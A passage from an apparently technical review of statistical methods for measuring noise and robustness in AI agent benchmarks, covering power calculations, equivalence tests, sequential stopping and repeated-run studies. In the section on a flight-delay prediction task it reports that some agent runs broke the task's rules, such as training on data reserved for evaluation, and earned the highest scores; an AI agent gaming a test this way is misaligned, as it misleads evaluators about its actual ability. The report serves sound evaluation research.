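Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. With 25 tasks, detecting a 5-point gap takes 29 runs of each task in each arm, or 1,450 runs in all. Higher power also takes more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gap on 500 tasks takes 15 runs for 95% power, up from 9 for lower power.

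The value of v matters just as much, and it must be measured on the agent under test. Across the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran, the standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point gap ranged from 8 to 51. The entries of 1 and 2 in the table are usable only if the evaluator already knows v from other data.

When N and K are already fixed, the evaluator can turn the rule around to find the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting:

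minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2v / (N × K)).

For 100 tasks with a run-to-run variance of v = 0.1, the smallest detectable gap is 12.5 points with one run per arm and 5.6 points with five. Single runs are therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who expects a 5-point gap.

For a claim about new tasks, Miller adds the variance between tasks, as in the earlier formula. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, and unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

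### More tasks or more repeats

How an evaluator divides a fixed number of runs between tasks and repeats matters a lot for a claim about new tasks, but not for a claim about the tested tasks alone, where the rule depends only on the product N × K. The following figures are for the earlier search-tool timeout that hurts a fifth of the tasks, with 500 runs in each arm.

| Tasks × runs per arm | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for new tasks |
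|---|---|---|
| 25 × 20 | 2.0 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 × 5 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 500 × 1 | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

If runs were the only expense, the best design for new tasks would be one run per arm on as many tasks as possible. But somebody has to write each task, build the perturbed version and check that it is still solvable. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of repeats for a single benchmark score when problems cost money too. Carried over to a gap, their calculation gives

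K = √[(v × cost of a task) / (variance of the effects × cost of a run)].

For the timeout, v is 0.1 and the variance of the effects is 0.04. If a new task costs as much as ten runs, the best K is 5. The exact number isn't critical. On their own benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that five repeats would make the interval 1.3% wider than the optimal number would if problems were ten times more expensive than assumed, and 9% wider if they were ten times cheaper.

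Zhou and colleagues doubt that repeats help much in general. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because about 80% of problems gave the same outcome in all five runs. That result applies to single scores, where most of the variance comes from differences in difficulty. Pairing removes those differences from the gap between two scores, so repeats can narrow the gap's interval far more. In the timeout example, unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new tasks by 59%. The models in the study also wrote each program in a single reply at a low temperature, and an agent that takes many steps may have a larger v.

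When the question is about one particular task, the only option is to repeat that task. If an agent succeeds about half the time, the planning rule with N = 1 gives 98 runs per arm to detect a 20-point fall. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports numbers of the same order for coding agents on a single task, with about 21 runs of each version needed to detect a model upgrade and between 39 and 113 to tell the agents apart. A developer checking which requests a new prompt has broken can realistically detect only the large failures.

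Running only part of a benchmark saves money, but the share of tasks needed to compare two agents varies widely between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished results from public leaderboards to see how many tasks would have led to the same verdict on which of two agents scored higher. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% undecided comparisons. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. The smaller SWE-bench Lite still left too many comparisons undecided at 95% of its tasks.

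These percentages don't transfer to a robustness test, because Huang treats the full benchmark's recorded results as the truth. A subset can therefore match the full benchmark's conclusion even if that conclusion was due to chance. One agent may score higher on tasks from one code repository while its rival scores higher on the others, so Huang requires every group of tasks to appear in the subset in roughly its original proportion. The same precaution makes sense in a robustness test when a perturbation may affect only some kinds of task.

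### What 45 single-run pairs can detect

Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SUDOBENCH*, publish one of the few power tables for an agent benchmark. Each item tests whether an agent carries out a request when authorized and refuses the same request when not, and the agent passes only if it does both. Siu and colleagues ran 45 such items once with and once without authorization information in the prompt, then compared the results with the exact McNemar test. The test's power depends on how many items change between pass and fail across the two conditions.

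| Items that flip, out of 45 | Smallest significant difference between gains and losses | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | none | none |
| 6 | 6 | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 8 | 18.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 26.6 points |
| 30 | 12 | 33.3 points |
| 45 | 15 | 42.4 points |

Five flips are too few to reach significance, even if all five go in the same direction. Beyond five, more flips add noise and increase the smallest gap the test can detect. A table from Siu and colleagues shows that a test with 45 flips will often miss a gap of 30 points. This is evidence against their suggestion that a small difference alongside many flips reflects a small or absent effect.

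An evaluator can't know the number of flips in advance but can estimate it from the rerun floor. If v = 0.1125, the floor is 22.5%, so about 10 of 45 items would flip between identical runs. The table then gives a detectable gap of 18.5 points, close to the 19.8 points from the planning rule. Single runs on 45 items were enough for Siu and colleagues because the main effects they found were often 40 to 60 points, but such runs could not reliably detect a perturbation that lowers an agent's score by 5 points.

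Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 10 flips out of 45, the smallest significant gap is 8/45, or 17.8 points. If the true gap is 5 points, about one test in 18 will be significant, and the measured gap in every one of those will be more than three times too large. The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. With 100 tasks, single runs and v = 0.1, a true gap of 4.5 points reaches significance 17% of the time, and the measured gap in those cases averages about 11 points. At 80% power, significant results overstate the gap by about an eighth on average.

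Siu and colleagues compare each measured effect with its minimum detectable effect and advise caution when the measured effect is smaller. Nine of their 136 significant results were below this minimum. The check is a sensible warning about weak evidence, but it can't identify exaggerated effects, because an effect inflated by chance is more likely to pass.

Exaggerated estimates also mislead evaluators who use them to plan the next test. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested whether faults that grow worse during a run harm agents more than constant faults of the same average severity. Their agents downloaded trade records from a simulated service that injects faults. In 400 simulated experiments, their design of 20 paired seeds detected an effect of 0.209, on a score from 0 to 1, with 99.8% power, and 12 seeds would have given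 92%. But the 0.209 came from an earlier single-seed comparison, and they later traced it to differences in the harness and a slow model running out of steps. The design could not rule out an effect of 0.058. Evaluators would do better to plan for the smallest effect that would change a decision, whatever size an earlier study reported.

### When a non-significant gap shows robustness

A non-significant gap doesn't show that an agent is robust. With 25 tasks, one run per arm and v = 0.1125, the standard error is 9.5 points, and a perturbation that truly lowers the score by 10 points will produce a significant gap only 18% of the time. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to developers who call a compressed model "near-lossless" on the basis of a McNemar test that found no difference, since a small enough evaluation would never find one.

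To show robustness, the evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that the perturbation has an effect large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the evaluator first chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out a true gap at least that large. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for a harmful gap as large as the margin and one for an equally large improvement. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero.

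Suppose an evaluator measures a gap of 3 points on 25 tasks with eight runs per arm. The standard error is 3.4 points, and the 90% interval runs from −2.5 to 8.5. The gap is not significant, and the agent is equivalent within 10 points, but the test is inconclusive for a margin of 5 points. If only harm matters, the evaluator can use a non-inferiority test, which checks just the upper end of the interval.

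*The Organization of Inference* (2026) gives an example of a failed equivalence test, which compared two configurations of an AI system on 40 tasks with a margin of 10 points. The two estimates of the difference were −10.0 and −9.6 points, with equivalence p-values of 0.500 and 0.471. An estimate exactly on the margin should give a p-value of 0.5, because the true difference is as likely to be outside the margin as inside it.

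An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any agent look robust. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends fixing the margin in advance and basing it on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise floor. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin that its data would have satisfied. It treats these figures as bounds on the effects that the data exclude and doesn't claim equivalence. This is a reasonable use of existing data, as long as readers can see that some of the bounds are too wide to be reassuring.

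The same rule works for a non-inferiority test, with 1.645 replacing 1.96 and the margin minus the expected true gap replacing the gap. With 25 tasks, a 5-point margin and v = 0.1125, the test needs 23 runs per arm if the perturbation has no effect. If the perturbation actually lowers the score by 2 points, it needs 62, because it then has to distinguish a 2-point drop from a 5-point one.

Incomplete records can also limit what an evaluator can show. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims equivalence within 5 points based on three runs per condition, but calls the result suggestive. Its data covered 5,000 problem instances, but nobody had linked each instance's outcomes across conditions, so a paired test was impossible. Saving a task identifier with each outcome would have allowed one without extra model calls.

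Even a tight interval around zero is weak evidence if the score couldn't have moved. In one version of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the average difference was 0.000, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.007, which would pass a margin of one point. But a model could change its score only by skipping a page after a fault, and none did in 120 runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't count this as a well-powered null result. Their power simulation could not have revealed the problem, because it applied the effect directly to the score. Evaluators can check for this problem by including a perturbation that is certain to do harm and confirming that the score falls.

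### Many models and many perturbations

If an evaluator tests twelve perturbations that have no effect at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is 46%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It works even when the tests are related, but it requires more runs. With five perturbations, each test has to reach the 1% level. In Bjarnason and colleagues' table, detecting a 2-point gap then takes 14 runs instead of 9.

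Large effects easily survive correction for multiple comparisons. Siu and colleagues made 90 comparisons of their main score, and 63 were significant at the 5% level. Of those 63, 51 remained significant at the Bonferroni threshold for 90 tests, which is about 0.00056.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and is never less powerful. The evaluator sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result above 0.05. In a follow-up experiment, Zhang and colleagues limited how many requests an agent could make and tested three models at two different limits, six tests in all. Four had p-values below 0.05.

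| Model and spare requests | p-value | Multiplied by | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 0.0011 | 6 | 0.0066 |
| GPT-5, none | 0.0076 | 5 | 0.0380 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, two | 0.0231 | 4 | 0.0924 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.0355 | 3 | 0.1065 |

Only the first two remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The other two may still be real effects, but this experiment can't distinguish them from the false alarms that six tests would occasionally produce.

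Robustness tests often compare several perturbed arms with one clean arm. If the clean arm scores unusually high or low by chance, every gap shifts in the same direction, and the agent can appear fragile or robust to every perturbation. Both corrections remain valid, but the evaluator should give the clean arm more runs because every comparison depends on it. With m perturbations and equal noise in all arms, the most efficient split gives the clean arm √m times as many runs as each perturbed arm, or twice as many when there are four perturbations.

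### Stopping early

If evaluators test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. Sequential tests let them stop early and save money on runs while keeping the overall chance at 5%, because they set stricter thresholds at each check.

The sequential probability ratio test, which *AgentAssay* (2026) applies to agents, allows a decision after every run. After each run, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far if the agent has got worse by their probability if it hasn't. The agent fails if this ratio is high enough and passes if it is low enough. Otherwise, the evaluator does another run. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, *AgentAssay* estimates an average of 52 runs when the agent hasn't got worse, about half as many as a fixed-size test needs. Its figure of 34 runs for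 an agent that has got worse looks too low, since the standard approximation gives about 53.

That test compares one arm with a fixed threshold, but a robustness test has two uncertain arms. An evaluator can adapt it to single-run pairs by looking only at the flips, as McNemar's test does. Suppose half of the flips are losses on average under a harmless perturbation, and the evaluator wants to distinguish this from a perturbation that makes 70% of them losses, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. By the same approximation, the test stops after an average of about 15 flips if the perturbation is harmless and 23 if it makes 70% of flips losses, compared with about 37 for a one-sided test of fixed size. The tasks have to come in random order, because otherwise a group of vulnerable tasks near the start could decide the result.

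A different approach is to stop collecting data once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this with Bayesian intervals and argues that they remain valid under any stopping rule. This is true of the posterior distribution, but the rate of false alarms is not capped, so an evaluator who keeps running until the interval excludes zero can still report too many harmless perturbations as harmful. Stopping when the interval reaches a chosen width largely avoids this, because the width depends little on whether the gap favours one arm. The method also requires the model to behave consistently throughout the session, which a commercial service may not guarantee.

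*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes another problem with stopping early, which is that two evaluators who follow the same rule can stop at different points and get different results. Early stopping also makes the measured gap likely to be exaggerated again, because the tests that stop soonest are those where chance has enlarged it.

### A plan from pilot to decision

Suppose a company has 50 tasks for its flight-booking agent and wants to know whether search-tool timeouts lower the agent's score by 5 points or more, in which case it would add a backup search service. The company names the timeout as its only main test and treats any other perturbations as exploratory, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

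The pilot runs each task three times in each arm, or 300 runs in total. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per task for a pilot, because v can't be estimated from one. With three runs, a task either gives the same outcome every time and contributes zero to v, or splits two to one and contributes one third. Suppose 15 of the 50 tasks split in the clean arm and 20 in the perturbed arm. Averaging over all 50 tasks gives estimates of v of 0.10 and 0.133, which sum to 0.233. The evaluator looks only at these splits and not at the gap, so the pilot runs can count towards the final result.

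The planning rule gives K = 7.84 × 0.233 / (50 × 0.05²) = 14.6. The evaluator rounds this up to 16 so that the runs can be split into two equal halves, which makes 1,600 runs including the pilot. Because the pilot gives only an estimate of v, the true requirement could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 runs. If it is about 19, 16 runs would still give about 74% power.

Spreading the same 1,600 runs over 100 tasks instead of 50 would give the same precision for a claim about only the tasks tested. For a claim about new booking tasks, the benefit of adding tasks depends on how much the effect varies between tasks. If the timeout causes a 25-point drop on a fifth of the tasks and no drop on the rest, the minimum detectable effect for new tasks is 6.2 points with 50 tasks and 5.5 with 100. Writing 50 more tasks for that improvement is probably not worthwhile, so the company keeps N = 50 and limits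 its claim to those tasks.

The choice of test follows from that claim. The evaluator shuffles the "clean" and "perturbed" labels among the 32 runs of each task, recomputes the gap several thousand times, and counts how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed gap. A sign-flip test on task averages would also be valid, but it treats differences between the tasks' effects as noise. If the timeout hurts only a fifth of the tasks, the sign-flip test has about a 60% chance of detecting the 5-point gap, compared with a little over 80% for shuffling runs.

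The evaluator uses an O'Brien–Fleming stopping rule, a standard choice in clinical trials. With two analyses, the rule requires p < 0.005 at the halfway point and p < 0.048 at the end. The evaluator interleaves the two arms' runs in random order so that a temporary server problem affects both. After eight runs per arm, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the test stops early only if the gap exceeds about 6.8 points. Otherwise it continues to 16 runs per arm, which reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

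When the test ends, a gap above about 3.4 points is significant evidence of harm. A gap below about 2.2 points puts the upper end of the 90% interval under 5 points, so the company can conclude that the agent is robust to timeouts within its chosen margin. If timeouts truly have no effect, the company has about a 90% chance of reaching that conclusion. A gap between 2.2 and 3.4 points supports neither claim, and the company would have to decide whether a firmer answer justifies a new test.

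## Studies that repeat identical runs

The pilot above measures run-to-run noise for one agent on 50 tasks. Several larger studies have also measured it by repeating identical runs. The problem predates language-model agents. In deep reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that randomness made claimed improvements hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that comparisons based on a few runs per task were unreliable.

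### Sixty thousand coding runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Automated unit tests, rather than a language model, graded each repair. Every combination of model and harness made ten passes through the tasks at the model's recommended temperature and ten at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between passes, in percentage points.

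| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

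The best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Two evaluators who each ran one pass would usually see a smaller difference, because the range grows with the number of passes. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes differ by 1.7 points on average and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't shrink the spread across the ten passes for any of the six combinations. At that setting the model always picks its most likely token, so in principle the passes should be identical, but small numerical differences in the model's server still change some tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues note that the spread sometimes grew. A standard deviation from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter, though, so their data are also consistent with no change. Miller objected to temperature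 zero because it increases variance between questions while removing run-to-run noise, but for these agents the noise remained.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the agent being tested. DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 11 percentage points lower at temperature zero in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym. With ten passes at each temperature, the standard error of the 11-point difference is under half a point, so chance can't explain it. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Another possibility is that always taking the most likely token makes the model produce a kind of text it rarely saw in training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Qwen3-32B, from which DeepSWE-preview was fine-tuned, solved an average of 16.4% of tasks in nano-agent at both temperatures.

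Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 0.3 points higher at temperature zero, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −1 to 1.6 points. Ten passes per setting were therefore enough to rule out an effect larger than about 2 points in either direction, whereas a non-significant result from single passes would have been much less informative.

### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues measured when identical runs diverge. They joined all the model text and tool responses in each trajectory into one sequence of tokens, then found the first position at which pairs of runs on the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32, respectively. Temperature zero delays the split, but it still comes within the first 1% of the trajectory.

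One pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero had opposite outcomes. The task was to change Paginator, a component of the Django web framework that splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over the pages directly. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, but one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first guessed a file path and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent put the new code in the wrong place, broke the syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and succeeded.

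The two runs in the example ended up far apart after a trivial difference in wording, but that difference may not have caused the different outcomes, since the runs could have diverged again at any later token. Testing whether it did would require restarting both runs from token 94 many times and comparing their success rates.

Runs that split early usually still reach the same result. DeepSWE-preview's runs in nano-agent typically split at token 5, yet the standard deviation of 1.0 point implies that two runs disagree on the outcome of only about 10% of tasks. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared tool calls instead of tokens and found that 60% of the divergence in behaviour began in the first two steps. Even when the agents had called the same tools in the same order, their written output was identical less than 5% of the time.

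### One task, 52 times

A company can't learn from a benchmark average how much an agent's work will vary on the company's own task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* measures this variation on one machine-learning task, in which an agent improves a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

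The study has 584 runs in three parts. The first part has 116 runs in a broad survey of six harnesses. The second has 312 runs, with six agents (three harnesses, each paired with two models) doing the job 52 times each. The third has 156 runs of the same three harnesses with a larger model. In the second part, the six agents' average scores spanned 0.0095, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.0107 across a typical agent's own runs. Two runs of the same agent differed by 0.0147 on average. Retraining a finished program reproduced its score to within about 0.0002, so almost none of this difference came from scoring.

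Comparing agents on a few runs each was therefore unreliable. When two harnesses using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs. Switching to the larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, or seven standard errors, but the smaller model would still have scored higher in 28% of single-run comparisons.

These figures exclude ten of the 312 runs, in which the agents broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. The one exception is the average difference of 0.0147, which covers all runs. The seven highest scores in the second part all came from the ten excluded runs. Including those runs raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so occasional cheating accounts for some of what looks like random variation in quality. The noise also depends on the test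 data. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the typical standard deviation fell to 0.0060, although the spread between agents shrank even more, to 0.0021.

### The intraclass correlation

Some of the variation in benchmark outcomes comes from differences between tasks and some from differences between runs of the same task. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the split as an intraclass correlation, a measure that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge whether repeated measurements agree:

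intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + v).

It is 1 if each task gives the same outcome on every run and 0 if all tasks have the same success probability. It equals the correlation between the outcomes of one clean run and one perturbed run per task when the perturbation is harmless. That correlation was 0.58 in the earlier example.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question they used from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA has 165 questions for general assistants, in three levels that require progressively more steps and tools. FRAMES questions require finding and combining facts from several documents, and the study used a random sample of 50. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across the models tested on FRAMES. The next table gives the GAIA results for two models with web search. The rerun floors in the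 table follow from the ICC and the average success rate, p, because v = (1 − ICC) × p × (1 − p).

| GAIA level and model | Success rate | Intraclass correlation | Rerun floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 15% |
| 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 18% |

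On Level 3, Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's single-run results as essentially unreliable and GPT-5 as much more consistent, although GPT-5's outcomes flip twice as often. GPT-4o's intraclass correlation is low because the model fails nearly every question, so its success rate varies little between questions compared with the noise. The correlation helps judge whether one run can separate hard tasks from easy ones. In a paired robustness test, however, differences in difficulty cancel and the error depends on v, so an evaluator who chose agents or tasks by this correlation could easily pick the noisier option.

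The paper's own FRAMES data contradict its further claim that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the correlation also improves. GPT-5 with search scored 77.3% and GPT-4o with search scored 63.5%, but GPT-5's correlation was lower, at 0.50 against 0.74. With 64 runs of each question, the standard error of this 14-point difference on the tested questions is about 0.7 points, so the gain is real.

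According to Mustahsan and colleagues, the estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials per question on Levels 1 and 2 and after about 32 on Level 3. GPT-4o's Level 3 figure fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Much of this drift comes from their formula, which estimates the variance between tasks from the spread of the tasks' average scores. With K trials per task, those averages still contain noise with variance v/K, where v is the variance between trials of the same task. On Level 1, that bias alone would raise GPT-4o's 0.56 to 0.64 at two trials, close to the reported 0.65. Subtracting v/K from the estimated between-task variance removes the bias, so evaluators don't need dozens of trials per question just to avoid it.

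### Separating the grader from the agent

Another language model graded the GAIA and FRAMES runs. Mustahsan and colleagues expected its inconsistency to be minimal but didn't measure it, so their v combines the agent's noise with the grader's.

The *MM-ToolSandBox* checks described earlier repeated both complete runs and the grading of fixed trajectories. Over three complete reruns, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Over three judgements of fixed trajectories, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. A complete rerun includes a fresh judgement, so subtracting the grader's variance from the total should leave the agent's. For GPT-5.4 this gives 1.21² − 0.95² = 0.56, or a standard deviation of 0.75 points. For Kimi 2.6 the result is negative, which is impossible for a variance. Three repeats are too few to separate the two sources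 of noise precisely, but the results suggest that the grader contributed a substantial part of it.

Counting changed verdicts is more direct. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two models each judge the same 100 trajectories three times. The verdict changed at least once on six trajectories for GPT-5-mini and four for Gemini 3 Flash, so two judgements by the same model disagreed on 3% to 4% of trajectories on average. That is a small part of the noise if 20% of tasks flip between runs, but most of it if only 5% do. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a test in which a coding model generates web pages, which are then operated in a browser and scored by a model. For one of the two coding models tested, most of the variation came from the browser session and the scoring.

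Judging a trajectory again usually takes far fewer resources than producing a new one, so a majority vote over several judgements is an efficient way to reduce this noise. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office and household requests that span several online services, uses a majority vote of three judgements.

Rerunning the same judge can't reveal a consistent bias. When *MM-ToolSandBox* replaced its judge with models from two other families, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate rose from 48.8% to 53.5% with one and 58.5% with the other. Such a bias largely cancels out in a robustness gap if the same judge grades both arms with equal leniency.

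### Stable totals and unstable tasks

On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points corresponds to the rerun floor of 22.5% calculated earlier, even though it makes the benchmark look fairly repeatable. The total hardly moves because gains and losses mostly cancel. If 100 of the 500 tasks flip at random, gains and losses typically differ by about √100 = 10 tasks, which moves the total by only 2 points. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the expected flips but raises the net change only by a factor of 1.4, so on larger benchmarks more tasks flip while the percentage score varies less.

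In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how agents operate parts of a screen such as sliders, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% on 278 tasks in both of two runs, yet 48 tasks (17.3%) changed outcome, 24 in each direction. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent at temperature zero went from 88 to 91 successes on 100 tasks, failing six it had previously solved and solving nine it had previously failed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in groups of five runs, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed outcomes.

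A total score can also be steady because few tasks have uncertain outcomes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 and always solved ten. If every run had the same 19.5% chance of success, an average over four runs per task would have a standard deviation of 1.75 points. The variation within tasks implies a standard deviation of only 1.01 points.

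Studies differ in how many times they repeat each task, so comparing noise across kinds of task requires a common unit. If three runs of a task have mixed outcomes, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the rerun floor is two thirds of the share of tasks with mixed outcomes. This conversion applies to two of the noisiest benchmarks. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), in which agents handle aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit, found mixed outcomes in 30.6% of model-task pairs over three runs. The figure for *MultiVerse* was 32.6% across its 71,280 runs. The table also includes *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents act when they should and hold back when they shouldn't, and *Unsatz* (2026), in which agents try to discover the laws of simulated worlds.

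| Tasks | Agents | Rerun floor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer use | GPT-6 Astra | 2% | *cua-speedrun* |
| Requests to carry out | GPT-5.5 | 6% | *AgentAbstain* |
| Requests to decline | GPT-5.5 | 11% | *AgentAbstain* |
| Software tasks | One small agent | 11% | *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* |
| Scientific discovery | DeepSeek and Gemini | 11% | *Unsatz* |
| Requests to carry out | Kimi K2.5 | 15% | *AgentAbstain* |
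| Aircraft emergencies | 12 models | 20% | *AeroCopilotBench* |
| Requests across services | 12 models in five harnesses | 22% | *MultiVerse* |
| Requests to decline | Kimi K2.5 | 25% | *AgentAbstain* |
| Scientific discovery | GPT and Claude | 25% | *Unsatz* |

The table is weak evidence about task types, because most rows also differ in the agent and the grader. How close the agent's success rate is to 50% probably matters more. In *Unsatz*, GPT and Claude solve about half the worlds and their results often flip between runs, while DeepSeek and Gemini fail most worlds every time. *AgentAbstain* has the fairest comparison, because the same agents attempted both kinds of request. For GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, decisions to hold back flipped more often than decisions to act (8.0% against 2.4% for Gemini 3 Flash).

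Models with similar success rates on the same tasks can vary by different amounts between runs. In *AeroCopilotBench*, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash both succeeded about 59% of the time, but qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three runs on 51% of tasks, compared with 42% for gemini-3.5-flash.

When an agent failed a cockpit run after skipping a required step, the researchers checked whether it had carried out that step in either of its other two runs. For ten of the 12 models, the agent had done so in more than half of these cases. A step missing from a perturbed run is therefore poor evidence that the perturbation caused the omission.

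### A noise floor as a decision rule

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reruns to decide which results to believe. They tested three ways of making four coding agents cheaper, on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. Running every combination three times would have cost about $7,500. Instead, they ran each unmodified agent three times on each benchmark, used the standard deviation s across those runs as its noise floor, and ran most of the modified agents once.

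The difference between one modified run and the average of three unmodified ones has a standard error of s × √(1 + 1/3). Hu and colleagues call a change robust if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 1.90 × s. For example, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 had a cost floor of 5.4% on the Verified tasks, so the cost of a single modified run had to differ by more than 10.25% for the change to count as robust. A set of instructions written by the researchers cut the cost by 41.7%.

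If s were known exactly, a modification with no effect would have a 10% chance of crossing this threshold in one direction or the other. But Hu and colleagues calculate that a standard deviation from three runs is uncertain by about 52%. Allowing for this with the t-distribution raises the chance to about 24%, and keeping it at 10% would take a threshold of about 3.4s. The 41.7% saving, at nearly eight times its floor, still exceeds this higher threshold. The paper also counts as robust a 7.9% saving for Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3 on the Pro tasks, but that saving is only 2.9 times its floor and falls below the higher threshold.

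Three runs give an imprecise estimate of the noise floor. On the same 200 tasks, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.87 points for Claude Code and 3.33 for Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3. The second figure is above the maximum expected from independent runs. With an average success rate of 75%, that maximum is 3.1 points, and it applies only if every task has the same chance of success.

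The rule also assumes that a modified agent is as noisy as the original. To check this, Hu and colleagues ran nine of the modified combinations three times. In one, the cost varied 2.4 times as much as in the unmodified agent, so they used the larger figure for that combination. With three runs on each side, a ratio that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the true noise were equal, so the check is too weak to confirm or refute the assumption.

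They needed the assumption because rerunning an unmodified agent gives no information about a modified one. Likewise, identical reruns in the clean arm estimate p and v but not q, so they don't show how a perturbation affects the agent. GPT-6 Astra might fail all 42 of the desktop tasks it reliably completes if someone moved a button, while an agent whose results vary between runs on a quarter of its tasks might be unaffected. A perturbation can also change how much results vary between runs. Yagubyan found that agents were 28% less consistent in the details of their tool calls when the task description was ambiguous, so a vaguer rewording could make an agent less repeatable even if its average success rate stays the same.

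## Benchmarks that run each task once clean and once perturbed

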